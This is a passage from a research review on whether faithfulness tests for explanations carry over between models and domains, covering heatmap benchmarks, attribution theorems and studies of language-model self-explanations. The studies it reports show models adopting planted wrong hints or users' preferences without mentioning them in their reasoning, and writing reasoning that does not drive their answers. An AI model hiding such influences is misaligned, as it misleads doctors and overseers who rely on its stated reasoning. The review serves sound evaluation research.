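The largest benchmark gives some support to makers who want to reuse old results. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attribution methods on flat images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface). They used three datasets and three network designs for each kind of data, including transformers, a newer design than the networks in the X-ray studies above. They scored the heatmaps with 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity, for 7,560 combinations in all, and ranked the methods.

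Within one kind of data, the rankings usually stayed similar across datasets and network designs. Klein and colleagues conclude that a method chosen for one dataset or network can transfer to others if the data are not too different. Elangovan and Ting cite this benchmark as confirmation of pervasive instability but leave out the stability it found within one kind of data. They also cite a study by Duan and colleagues in which the ranking of eight methods varied markedly across networks and datasets. The two benchmarks may disagree partly because Klein and colleagues combined many measures, which reduces the effect of any single measure's quirks.

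The exceptions include Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose rankings differed more between network designs than those of most other methods. Klein and colleagues suggest that the layer these methods use holds different kinds of information in different designs. Both of Elangovan and Ting's methods belong to this family, so their result fits the benchmark. Rankings also shifted substantially between kinds of data, and the Grad-CAM family always scored higher for faithfulness on flat images than on three-dimensional scans. A hospital that moved from X-rays to CT volumes could not assume that the same method would remain a good choice.

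The measures also often disagreed. On 2D images, Grad-CAM++ ranked second out of 17 on one faithfulness measure and sixteenth on another. The measures disagreed most about the extra methods available for transformers, which use the network's attention values, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the image influences the others. A maker could choose a measure that gives almost any of these methods a good score.

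More importantly, Klein and colleagues ranked methods against each other and did not measure how faithful any of them was in absolute terms. A method that ranks first on two networks may produce accurate heatmaps on one and misleading heatmaps on the other, where its rivals are even worse. The benchmark can help a maker choose a method to try on a new network, but it can't show that the heatmaps will be good enough for a radiologist to rely on.

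### Why no method suits every question

Two mathematical results help explain these findings, although both are easy to overstate. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular attribution methods all fit a simple model, in effect a straight line, to the complicated one near a particular input. The methods differ in how they measure the fit and in which altered inputs they measure it on, known as the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad, for example, adds a little random noise to the input, while occlusion removes one feature at a time.

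Suppose a model's risk score is 0 at a body temperature of 37 °C and rises by 10 points for every degree above or below that. For a patient at 38 °C, a good local explanation is that each extra degree adds 10 points. This is right for anyone between 37 and 39 °C. But for a patient at 35 °C, it implies a score of −20 when the true score is 20.

A different straight line would not solve the problem. The best line for the whole range from 35 to 39 °C is flat, at 10 points, and it is still wrong by up to 10 points. Han and colleagues call this kind of minimum error the distance between the model f and the family G of simple models:

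d(f, G) = the smallest value, over all g in G, of the largest error of g on any input

A "no free lunch" theorem for explanations states that for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G), the largest error of the best simple model. In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the line from the patient to the input on which the explanation is most wrong. The explanation's largest error on that line is at least d(f, G), because every simple model is wrong by at least that much somewhere.

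The theorem needs hardly any assumptions about the model, except that the model can't itself be a straight line. In that case, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The theorem also shows only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may consist of patients no hospital will ever see. It does not cover Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++, which Han and colleagues list as outside their framework. The theorem is at most an analogy for Elangovan and Ting's experiment, though they present it as formal grounding for their findings.

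Two methods can explain the same prediction differently and both be right, because each describes how the model responds to a different set of changes to the input. A test therefore has to specify which changes matter to the user, and that choice can determine which method scores best. Han and colleagues showed this on a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. When they tested explanations by setting features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and two other methods did best. When they added random noise to the features instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Many makers test by deleting features, which favours some methods over others.

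### Why a score can mislead about behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can work out from an attribution score how the model would respond if a feature changed. Their theorems cover methods with two properties, which SHAP and another common method, Integrated Gradients, both have. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline:

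sum of all scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An explanation method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. Both properties sound desirable, and developers often cite them as reasons to trust SHAP.

The baseline causes the problem. Imagine a model that uses only blood pressure, with a single comparison patient at 110 as the baseline, and a patient at 150 whose risk is 30%. In one version of the model, risk is 30% at 110, falls steadily to 20% at 130 and climbs back to 30% at 150. Lowering the patient's blood pressure to 130 would cut the risk by a third, but the score for blood pressure must be 30 − 30 = 0, and a doctor would naturally conclude that blood pressure doesn't matter for this patient. In another version, risk is 10% at 110, rises to 30% at 140 and stays there. The score is 20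 points, but lowering the patient's blood pressure from 150 to 145 would not change the risk.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can always happen. For any behaviour near the patient and any score, there is a model with exactly that behaviour and that score, because its behaviour far from the patient can be adjusted until the score comes out as required. It follows that a user who has only the score can't be sure of beating a coin toss. In terms of a diagnostic test for whether the model has some behaviour:

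specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which is already the limit.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with a different pattern elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition. The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still be useful for a typical hospital model.

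Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, which included credit approvals and wine chemistry, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence against the methods than it sounds, because the features were single pixels, and radiologists don't need to know how making one pixel slightly brighter would change the output.

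Later theory suggests that the size of the feature matters. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions, but scores for groups of features can succeed. The type of model also matters. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a local explanation tells the user nothing useful about a model that could be any polynomial, because some polynomial will always match the prediction and slope for one patient while giving any predictions for a list of others. The explanation does narrow down the model's possible behaviour if its slope is known to be limited and to change smoothly.

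Testing is still useful despite these results, but a maker needs a reason specific to its model to believe that a score predicts the model's behaviour. If two products give the same SHAP value, for instance, that is no evidence that they would respond alike to a change in the patient. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether a classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray, the tester changes the watermark many times and watches the output. If each random change has a 10% chance of revealing the reliance, 22 changes will reveal it about 90% of the time.

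The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, provided the output can't change too abruptly. A maker can do this before release, but a doctor can't do it for each patient. The maker can also use the results to check whether the heatmaps highlight the watermark on the images where it affects the output. If the maker retrains the network, it has to repeat the runs, since the new version may rely on something else.

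## Whether test results carry over from one language model to another

Language models raise the same problem as image networks, and an early study suggested that results would not transfer well. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy had several open models classify texts, such as film reviews as positive or negative, and explain each answer by editing the text so that it would get the opposite answer, listing the words that mattered most, or blanking out the important words. The researchers then showed the altered text to the same model in a new conversation and checked whether its answer changed as the explanation implied.

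Faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the form of explanation. When the task was to classify text as positive or negative, edited texts were the most faithful form for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blanked-out texts for Falcon 40B. A developer that tested only one of these models and used its best form for all three would have chosen wrongly for the other two.

### Three chatbots on the same medical questions

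Afolabi and colleagues ran the same tests on ChatGPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and Google's Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In one test, three models each gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each step with a quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. In each model, only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues read this as likely evidence that the stated reasons often didn't drive the answers.

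The test may mostly reflect how exam questions are written, since they tend to contain more clues than a reader needs. In the published example, a baby has recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual blood cells. After the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", a reader could still learn from the next sentence that he had been in hospital several times with infections. So a doctor who had relied on that clue would give the same answer.

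Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, but they compare percentages with different bases. For ChatGPT, 31% of removals produced the right answer on questions it first got wrong, and 5% produced a wrong answer on questions it first got right. Since ChatGPT started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, the removals spoiled more answers than they corrected, as they did for the other two models.

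A second test used three worked examples with the correct answer at position B, to see whether the models would then favour B. They didn't, so the test couldn't show whether their explanations would mention such a bias.

The models did differ on the hint test, in which the researchers added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The ratings in the last two rows of the table come from five doctors and ten laypeople, who scored the models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum on a scale from 1 to 5.

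| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that matched the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Doctors' rating of medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Laypeople's rating of trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

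ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all easy to mislead, but only Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint. A tester who had examined ChatGPT alone would have predicted Gemini's result correctly and Claude's very badly. Claude's 51% rate of mentioning the hint applies only to wrong hints, because none of its explanations mentioned a correct one. Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler mentions.

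The ratings measured the quality of the replies and were a poor guide to their faithfulness. Doctors rated ChatGPT's replies the most accurate and complete, yet it never acknowledged a hint in its explanations. Laypeople found ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about equally trustworthy. Their trust rose with the doctors' accuracy ratings for Gemini's replies (a correlation of 0.47) but hardly at all for ChatGPT's (0.03) or Claude's (0.12). This contrast is only suggestive, because each correlation is based on 30 replies and is one of 45 in the study.

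Newer versions have since replaced all three models. A hospital choosing a chatbot today would have to assume that these results still hold, or run the tests again.

### What 18 models have in common

The best evidence that test results carry over between models comes from Mayne and colleagues, who ran their prediction test on 18 models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five language models, four of them among the 18, predicted each model's answers with and without its explanations.

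The questions came from seven datasets. Three were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer, and the others covered income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For all except the moral dilemmas, the researchers paired real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Using real records avoids the odd or impossible patients that appear when a tester edits one detail at a time, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

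The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations therefore raised accuracy by 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 34.7% of the possible improvement. On this measure, 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

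Every model scored above zero, from 11.0% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information, and it gives makers some reason to expect the same of models outside the study.

On this measure, the amount of information can to some extent be inferred from other models. Excluding the three smallest models, the other 15 scored between 24.2% and 36.5%, so a guess of 32% for each would have been wrong by no more than eight points.

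One reason for the similarity is that much of the information in an explanation isn't specific to the model that wrote it. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the predictors still got about nine-tenths of the benefit. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Model-specific information added only 1.7 to 4.3 points. An explanation may help mainly by showing how language models in general weigh the facts about a heart patient, and that part should carry over well.

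Models can also share flaws. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

The averages also obscure failures in particular combinations of model and task. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the moral dilemmas, where its explanations made the predictors considerably worse. All four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores on this task. A maker who knew only that explanations help on average in every model would have wrongly expected them to help here in a third of the models.

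The score also depends on which predictor reads the explanations. Explanations removed about a third of the three weaker predictors' errors but only about a quarter of the two stronger predictors' errors, which were fewer to begin with. None of the predictors was human. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* cites a 2023 study in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped to predict the model.

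Some changes to a configuration seem harmless. When Mayne and colleagues changed the role in Qwen 3 32B's prompt, for instance from a doctor to an oncologist to a breast oncologist, the model's average score stayed between 26% and 30%. But they warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

### How often reasoning models admit a hint

Scores on the hint test vary much more. A 2025 study of two reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. It used 498 multiple-choice questions and several kinds of hint, and counted 10,276 cases in which a text hint had changed a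 model's answer to the wrong one the hint suggested.

The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint under the three scoring methods that Young compared. The second method uses a panel of three language models, and in the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

| Model | Word patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
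| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
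| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The rates in the last column range from 39.7% to 89.9%. Using the overall rate of 69.7% as the estimate for every model would give an error of 30 points for Seed-1.6-Flash and 20 points for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Rates from different studies are barely comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in a 2025 study but 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the scoring method. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the newer study used more explicit hints and broader scoring, and that the provider may have updated the model. The scoring method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under Young's second method and seventh under the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

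Much of the disagreement concerns hints that cite a professor's opinion. In a typical chain of thought, the model notes that the professor favours B, works through the chemistry and also concludes B. The second method counts this as an admission because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 often doesn't, because the text presents the conclusion as independent. For this kind of hint, the second method gives 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gives 53.9%. The stricter figure may understate the text's value, since a doctor who reads it at least learns that the model had seen someone else's opinion. But the doctor might also take the model's agreement as a second opinion when the model had only repeated the professor's.

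The rate at which a model's explanations acknowledge hints can also vary widely by type of hint, which an overall rate doesn't show. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate was 84.9% overall but only 16.7% for hints claiming that the model had given a certain answer before. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 96.4% for hints about how an automatic grader would mark the question and 24.2% for hints citing the professor. A hospital buying a model would want to see the rate for hints that cite an expert's opinion, because a senior colleague's opinion is a more likely influence there than a grading system.

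Which text the doctor sees also matters. A keyword search found the hint in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought and in none of its final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 99.3% and 79.9%. Final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, so Young goes further than the evidence in describing such gaps as suppression. But a good score for the chain of thought would be irrelevant to a product that displays only final answers.

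The hint test is becoming less useful for some of the strongest closed models because they no longer follow the hints. In an online summary of their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Claude 4.1 Opus, a later version of Opus 4, gave the wrong answer suggested by Afolabi and colleagues' hints 80% of the time. A likely reason is that their hint stated the supposedly correct answer outright, as if the person asking already knew it, whereas older hints usually gave someone's opinion. A model that ignores hints worded one way may therefore still follow hints worded another way.

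### A shared direction with different amounts

The most recent comparison is by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with cues about the user's preference. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in a document retrieved by a software tool. Some stated the preference directly, and others were raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer it. When an answer sided with the user, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

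In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when a tool had supplied it, and more often when the preference was explicit. A tester could predict with some confidence that a sixteenth model would show the same pattern, but not how large the effect would be. The gap between preferences in the message and those supplied by a tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

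This could matter for a hospital assistant that retrieves patient records. If the pattern holds for clinical opinions, which Gema and colleagues did not test, another clinician's mistaken opinion in the record would be less likely to appear in the assistant's reasoning than the same opinion typed by the doctor. A developer that tested only typed messages would then overestimate how much the reasoning discloses, and could not use results from other models to work out the size of the error.

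Remedies also carried over poorly between models. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. They measured how often a model adopted the user's preference without recording the decision, and compared preferences in the user's message with preferences from a tool. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two rates in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded decisions became more common for preferences in the user's message, so disclosure did not improve.

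The same model can also do well on one test of disclosure and badly on another. GPT-OSS-120B ranked second for admitting hints in Young's study, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. In Gema and colleagues' study, it often sided with the user but seldom recorded that decision. The first test covered admitting to a hint about the correct answer, and the second covered admitting to a tailored opinion. Anyone using a published score therefore has to check which kind of disclosure the test measured.

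### Size, family and training as predictors

A maker could avoid some testing if a known feature of a model, such as its size, predicted its score. Size does help to identify very weak models. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the normalised gain rose with each increase in size in the Qwen 3 family, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion weights to 35.6% at 32 billion. Gemma 3 rose from 17.5% at 1 billion to 36.5% at 4 billion, but its larger versions scored slightly lower. The closed models showed no clear trend. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, the largest of its family, scored 28.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%.

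Model size was an even weaker predictor of hint admission, accounting for about 7% of the variation across Young's 12 models. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B each have 32 billion weights, but their admission rates were 56.3% and 81.0%, respectively.

Young concludes that training method and model family are better predictors than size, but the study's figures give little support for family. Only three of the nine families have more than one model in the study. The two models in each of those families differ by 15, 12 and 24 points, an average of 17, which is about the same as the average difference across all pairs of the 12 models. Three pairs are too few to rule out a family effect, but a maker couldn't safely assume, for example, that DeepSeek-R1's result applies to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

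Training probably matters, but the usual labels for it are too coarse to show how. Young lists both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring model as trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The two could still differ greatly in what they practised and what earned a reward.

Mayne and colleagues obtained better evidence by following one model, Olmo 3, through its training, using the intermediate versions its developers publish. The normalised gain stayed flat or fell during the early stages, when the model learned from large amounts of text. It generally rose in the later stages, when the model learned to act as an assistant and solve problems. One late stage, which taught the model to answer without a long chain of thought, lowered the gain again. The study doesn't show whether other model families follow the same pattern.

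The effect of a setting can also differ between models. Gema and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the two GPT-OSS models, which makes them write longer chains of thought, and unrecorded tailoring became less common in every condition, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change. A maker that raised reasoning effort to improve disclosure would have to measure the result on its own model.

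## Whether test results carry over from one domain to another

A maker may also keep the model and the explanation method but sell the system for a new use. Researchers often test written reasoning on arithmetic, logic puzzles or film reviews, so a hospital that wants to use their results needs to know whether those results apply to medicine.

### An audit of medical reasoning

In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published an audit of the reasoning that language models write when they answer medical questions. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four public question sets. Eleven of the models were open, including four with extra medical training and two that write long chains of thought. They made 30 kinds of edit and collected about 364,000 answers. Seventeen kinds altered the chain of thought, such as cutting it short, deleting a step or changing a number. The rest altered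 the question, such as changing the patient's age, turning "reports" into "does not report" or removing a sentence.

After editing a question, they checked whether the new chain of thought mentioned the new wording and whether the answer changed. In the mountain sickness example, where "acute" became "chronic", neither happened. Xu and colleagues call this outcome decoupling, and they measure how common it is:

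decoupling rate = (edits that the text ignores and that leave the answer unchanged) / (all scored edits)

They calculated the rate from edits that changed the patient's age or sex, the severity of a condition, or whether the patient had a symptom. It averaged 72.9% across the 11 open models. The researchers could not calculate it for the closed models because they had not saved those models' reasoning. The table shows how often each of the four possible outcomes occurred for some of the models.

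| Model | Text mentions edit, answer stays | Text mentions edit, answer changes | Text ignores edit, answer stays (decoupling) | Text ignores edit, answer changes | Accuracy before edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% | 4.1% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 94.0% | 5.6% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% | 51% |
| Med42-8B | 13.3% | 3.2% | 68.1% | 15.4% | 66% |
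| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% | 60% |
| Meditron-7B | 13.5% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 52.5% | 24% |
| Average of 11 models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% | 53% |

Two other tests supported the same conclusion. In one, the researchers gave each model its own chain of thought with a step damaged or missing and asked it to continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. In the other, they asked nine open models to answer with and without written reasoning. The median model was 0.4 points less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B was 12.1 points less accurate. Xu and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning is largely decorative.

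### What the decoupling rate can show

A low decoupling rate is not necessarily a good sign. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, but its answers were right only 24% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Its decoupling rate was low because more than half of the edits changed its answer without appearing in its text. BioMistral-7B had the highest rate, which is also misleading because it wrote about 21 words per question, compared with about 160 for the models overall, and this left little room to mention anything.

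An unchanged answer proves little by itself, because a good doctor would usually have kept the same answer too. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of cases neither thought that the correct answer had clearly changed. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it includes questions that one or both clinicians found ambiguous. They agreed in only 60.4% of cases that the answer had not changed, and the stricter clinician classed 26.9% of the edited questions as invalid.

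The rate therefore depends mainly on whether the text mentions the edit, and leaving it out can be reasonable. About 60% of the scored edits changed the patient's age or sex, based on the published figures for how often each edit could be applied. If age makes no difference to the diagnosis, a doctor's notes on the reasoning might omit it both before and after the edit. The decoupling rate counts such an omission the same way as the mountain sickness example, which is more serious because the text describes a condition that the question no longer mentions.

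To check whether their search for particular words had missed paraphrases, Xu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the edit. The average rate was 74.3%, almost the same as before. Missed paraphrases are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check doesn't separate harmless omissions from harmful ones. The audit is good evidence that a doctor can't treat this text as a record of how a model handled the patient's details, though it doesn't show that 72.9% of the reasoning was unfaithful.

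### The audit's runs outside medicine

Xu and colleagues also ran the four models with extra medical training on school arithmetic and on general yes-or-no questions. They did not measure the decoupling rate there, since it relies on clinical edits to the question. Instead, they edited only the chain of thought and used a secondary score:

score = ½ × (share of damaging edits that change the answer) + ½ × (share of harmless edits that leave it unchanged)

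Deleting a step counts as a damaging edit, and swapping a word for a synonym counts as a harmless one. If damaging edits change 60% of answers and harmless edits leave 90% unchanged, the score is the average of the two, 0.75. A model that never changes its answer scores 0.5, and so does one that always changes it.

Med42-8B's scores on arithmetic and general questions were each within 0.005 of its medical score. Meditron-7B scored 0.037 higher on arithmetic than on medical questions, and 0.060 lower on general questions. BioMistral-7B scored 0.50 on medical questions and 0.84 on arithmetic, and OpenBioLLM-8B showed a similar pattern. Both models write very little, and Xu and colleagues attribute the jumps to how short the text is. They conclude that the main divide is between models that write out their reasoning and models that barely do, rather than between medicine and other domains.

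The secondary score can't support that conclusion. Every model averaged between 0.50 and 0.54 on the medical questions, so Med42-8B's steady result means only that the score detected almost nothing in any domain. The medical scores also include edits to the question, most of which leave the original answer defensible. A model that reasoned perfectly would usually keep its answer after these edits and score about 0.5 on them. Xu and colleagues recognise this problem and therefore made the decoupling rate their main measure.

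The edits to the chain of thought also do different amounts of damage in different domains. One edit shifts a number by a few units, and another inserts remarks such as a reminder about the order of operations. A wrong number can ruin a calculation, but in a medical explanation it may affect a detail that has no bearing on the diagnosis.

BioMistral-7B's score of 0.84 means that damaging edits changed its arithmetic answers 68 percentage points more often than harmless edits did. The researchers believe this is a quirk of very short text, and they may be right. If the effect is real, the model's answers depended on its written reasoning in arithmetic but not in medicine, which would be a large difference between domains. The audit has only two models on each side of the supposed divide, so it does not settle whether results carry over.

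### One test in several domains

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran the same test on 16 models and up to six tasks. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. In one example, a man with bladder cancer develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. Claude Opus wrote one step that identified the drug cisplatin as the cause and another about how it acts on DNA. The model gave the same answer after the researchers removed either step, so neither counted as necessary.

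The table shows the share of steps whose removal changed the answer.

| Model | Film reviews | Arithmetic | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Grok-4 (reasoning mode) | 1.4% | 15.7% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | under 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 10.9% | 1% |

A maker that relied on tests with film reviews or arithmetic would have overestimated o4-mini's medical result by more than 60 points and underestimated Grok-4's. A maker therefore cannot predict a model's medical result by subtracting a fixed amount from its results in other domains. Scores also differ widely between non-medical domains. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 1% on arithmetic and 39% on sorting news articles by topic. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that it is essential to evaluate each model in each domain.

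Some of these differences may come from the test. Basu and Chakraborty think o4-mini's medical score is low because it wrote concise answers with fewer separate steps. GPT-OSS-120B wrote several steps for 99% of film reviews but for only 38% of medical questions, and the test can't score an answer that has no steps.

Removing a step also matters less when the rest of the text contains the same evidence. The researchers tested this with short invented tasks. When a review contained a single clue, removing a step changed the answer in 8% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3% for Claude Opus and 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. With conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figures rose to 28%, 35% and 30%. MiniMax-M2.5 scored at least 99% on both tasks, so the arrangement of the evidence made little difference for that model.

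This matters within medicine as well as between domains. A single blood test can settle some diagnoses, but others require a doctor to weigh conflicting findings. This difference alone could make a model do well on one set of medical questions and badly on another, much as heatmaps did better for some chest diseases than for others.

### News summaries, medical advice and social bias

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the prediction test. GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and explained its approach, for example by stating that a summary should include the key event. The researchers gave it new articles to which the explanation applied and checked how many of the elements it had listed appeared in the summaries. In the medical task, the model answered questions from a Taiwanese health website.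 Its explanations linked patients' details to suggestions, and the researchers checked whether it made the same suggestions for new patients with the same details.

Human annotators found 81% to 89% of the expected elements in the news summaries but only 51% to 59% in the medical advice. In a larger run with three models, scored by GPT-4 Turbo, the better kind of explanation also depended on the domain. The table shows the share of expected elements that appeared.

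| Model | News, explanation before answer | News, explanation after answer | Medical advice, explanation before answer | Medical advice, explanation after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93% | 84% | 48% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 78% | 46% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 74% | 66% | 56% | 66% |

For all three models, the kind of explanation that did better on news did worse on medical advice, so a developer that had compared them only on news would have chosen the worse kind for medical advice. In the earlier run with human annotators, however, explanations given after the answer did better in both domains.

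The size of the gap between domains is hard to interpret because the researchers asked for different kinds of explanation in each. For news, they told the model to keep its explanation abstract and warned that it would be heavily penalised for specifics. An explanation saying that the summary will include the key event fits almost any competent summary, so it is much less likely to prove wrong than one saying that the model will recommend a particular treatment.

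The method itself also worked less well in medicine. GPT-4 Turbo had to divide each explanation into separate points, which it did correctly for 96% of the news explanations and 57% of the medical ones. It also had to invent new cases that contained every relevant detail. It managed this for nearly all the news articles but only 52 of 90 patients, and the researchers dropped the rest.

Limpijankit and colleagues argue that the low medical scores still reflect the model's behaviour. When they gave the model its earlier explanation and asked it to follow that explanation in the new cases, it scored 100%. This shows that the measure gives a high score when a model follows its explanation, but a vague explanation is still easier to follow than a specific one. The researchers also suggest that the method may suit tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarising, better than tasks that depend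 on knowledge.

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, made a more even comparison. They applied the concept-based test from *Walk the Talk?* to medical exam questions and to questions that invite stereotypes about two people. The score is the correlation between actual and implied influence, so a perfect match scores 1. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models scored as follows:

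| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.61 | 0.17 | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.22 | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.29 | 44% |

The drop is large in all three models, but each score is based on just 20 questions. The 90% confidence interval for every medical score in the table includes zero and overlaps the interval for the same model's social-bias score. The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions.

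A model's knowledge could also lower its medical faithfulness score. If GPT-4.1-mini can still find the diagnosis when any one clue is removed, no clue has much influence on the answer, and the correlation is mostly noise. This would fit the fact that the most accurate model had the lowest faithfulness score.

McMillan and colleagues also report that the best number of worked examples depends on the model and the domain, but the differences in score are often tiny. On medical questions, for example, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.205 with three examples and 0.206 with ten.

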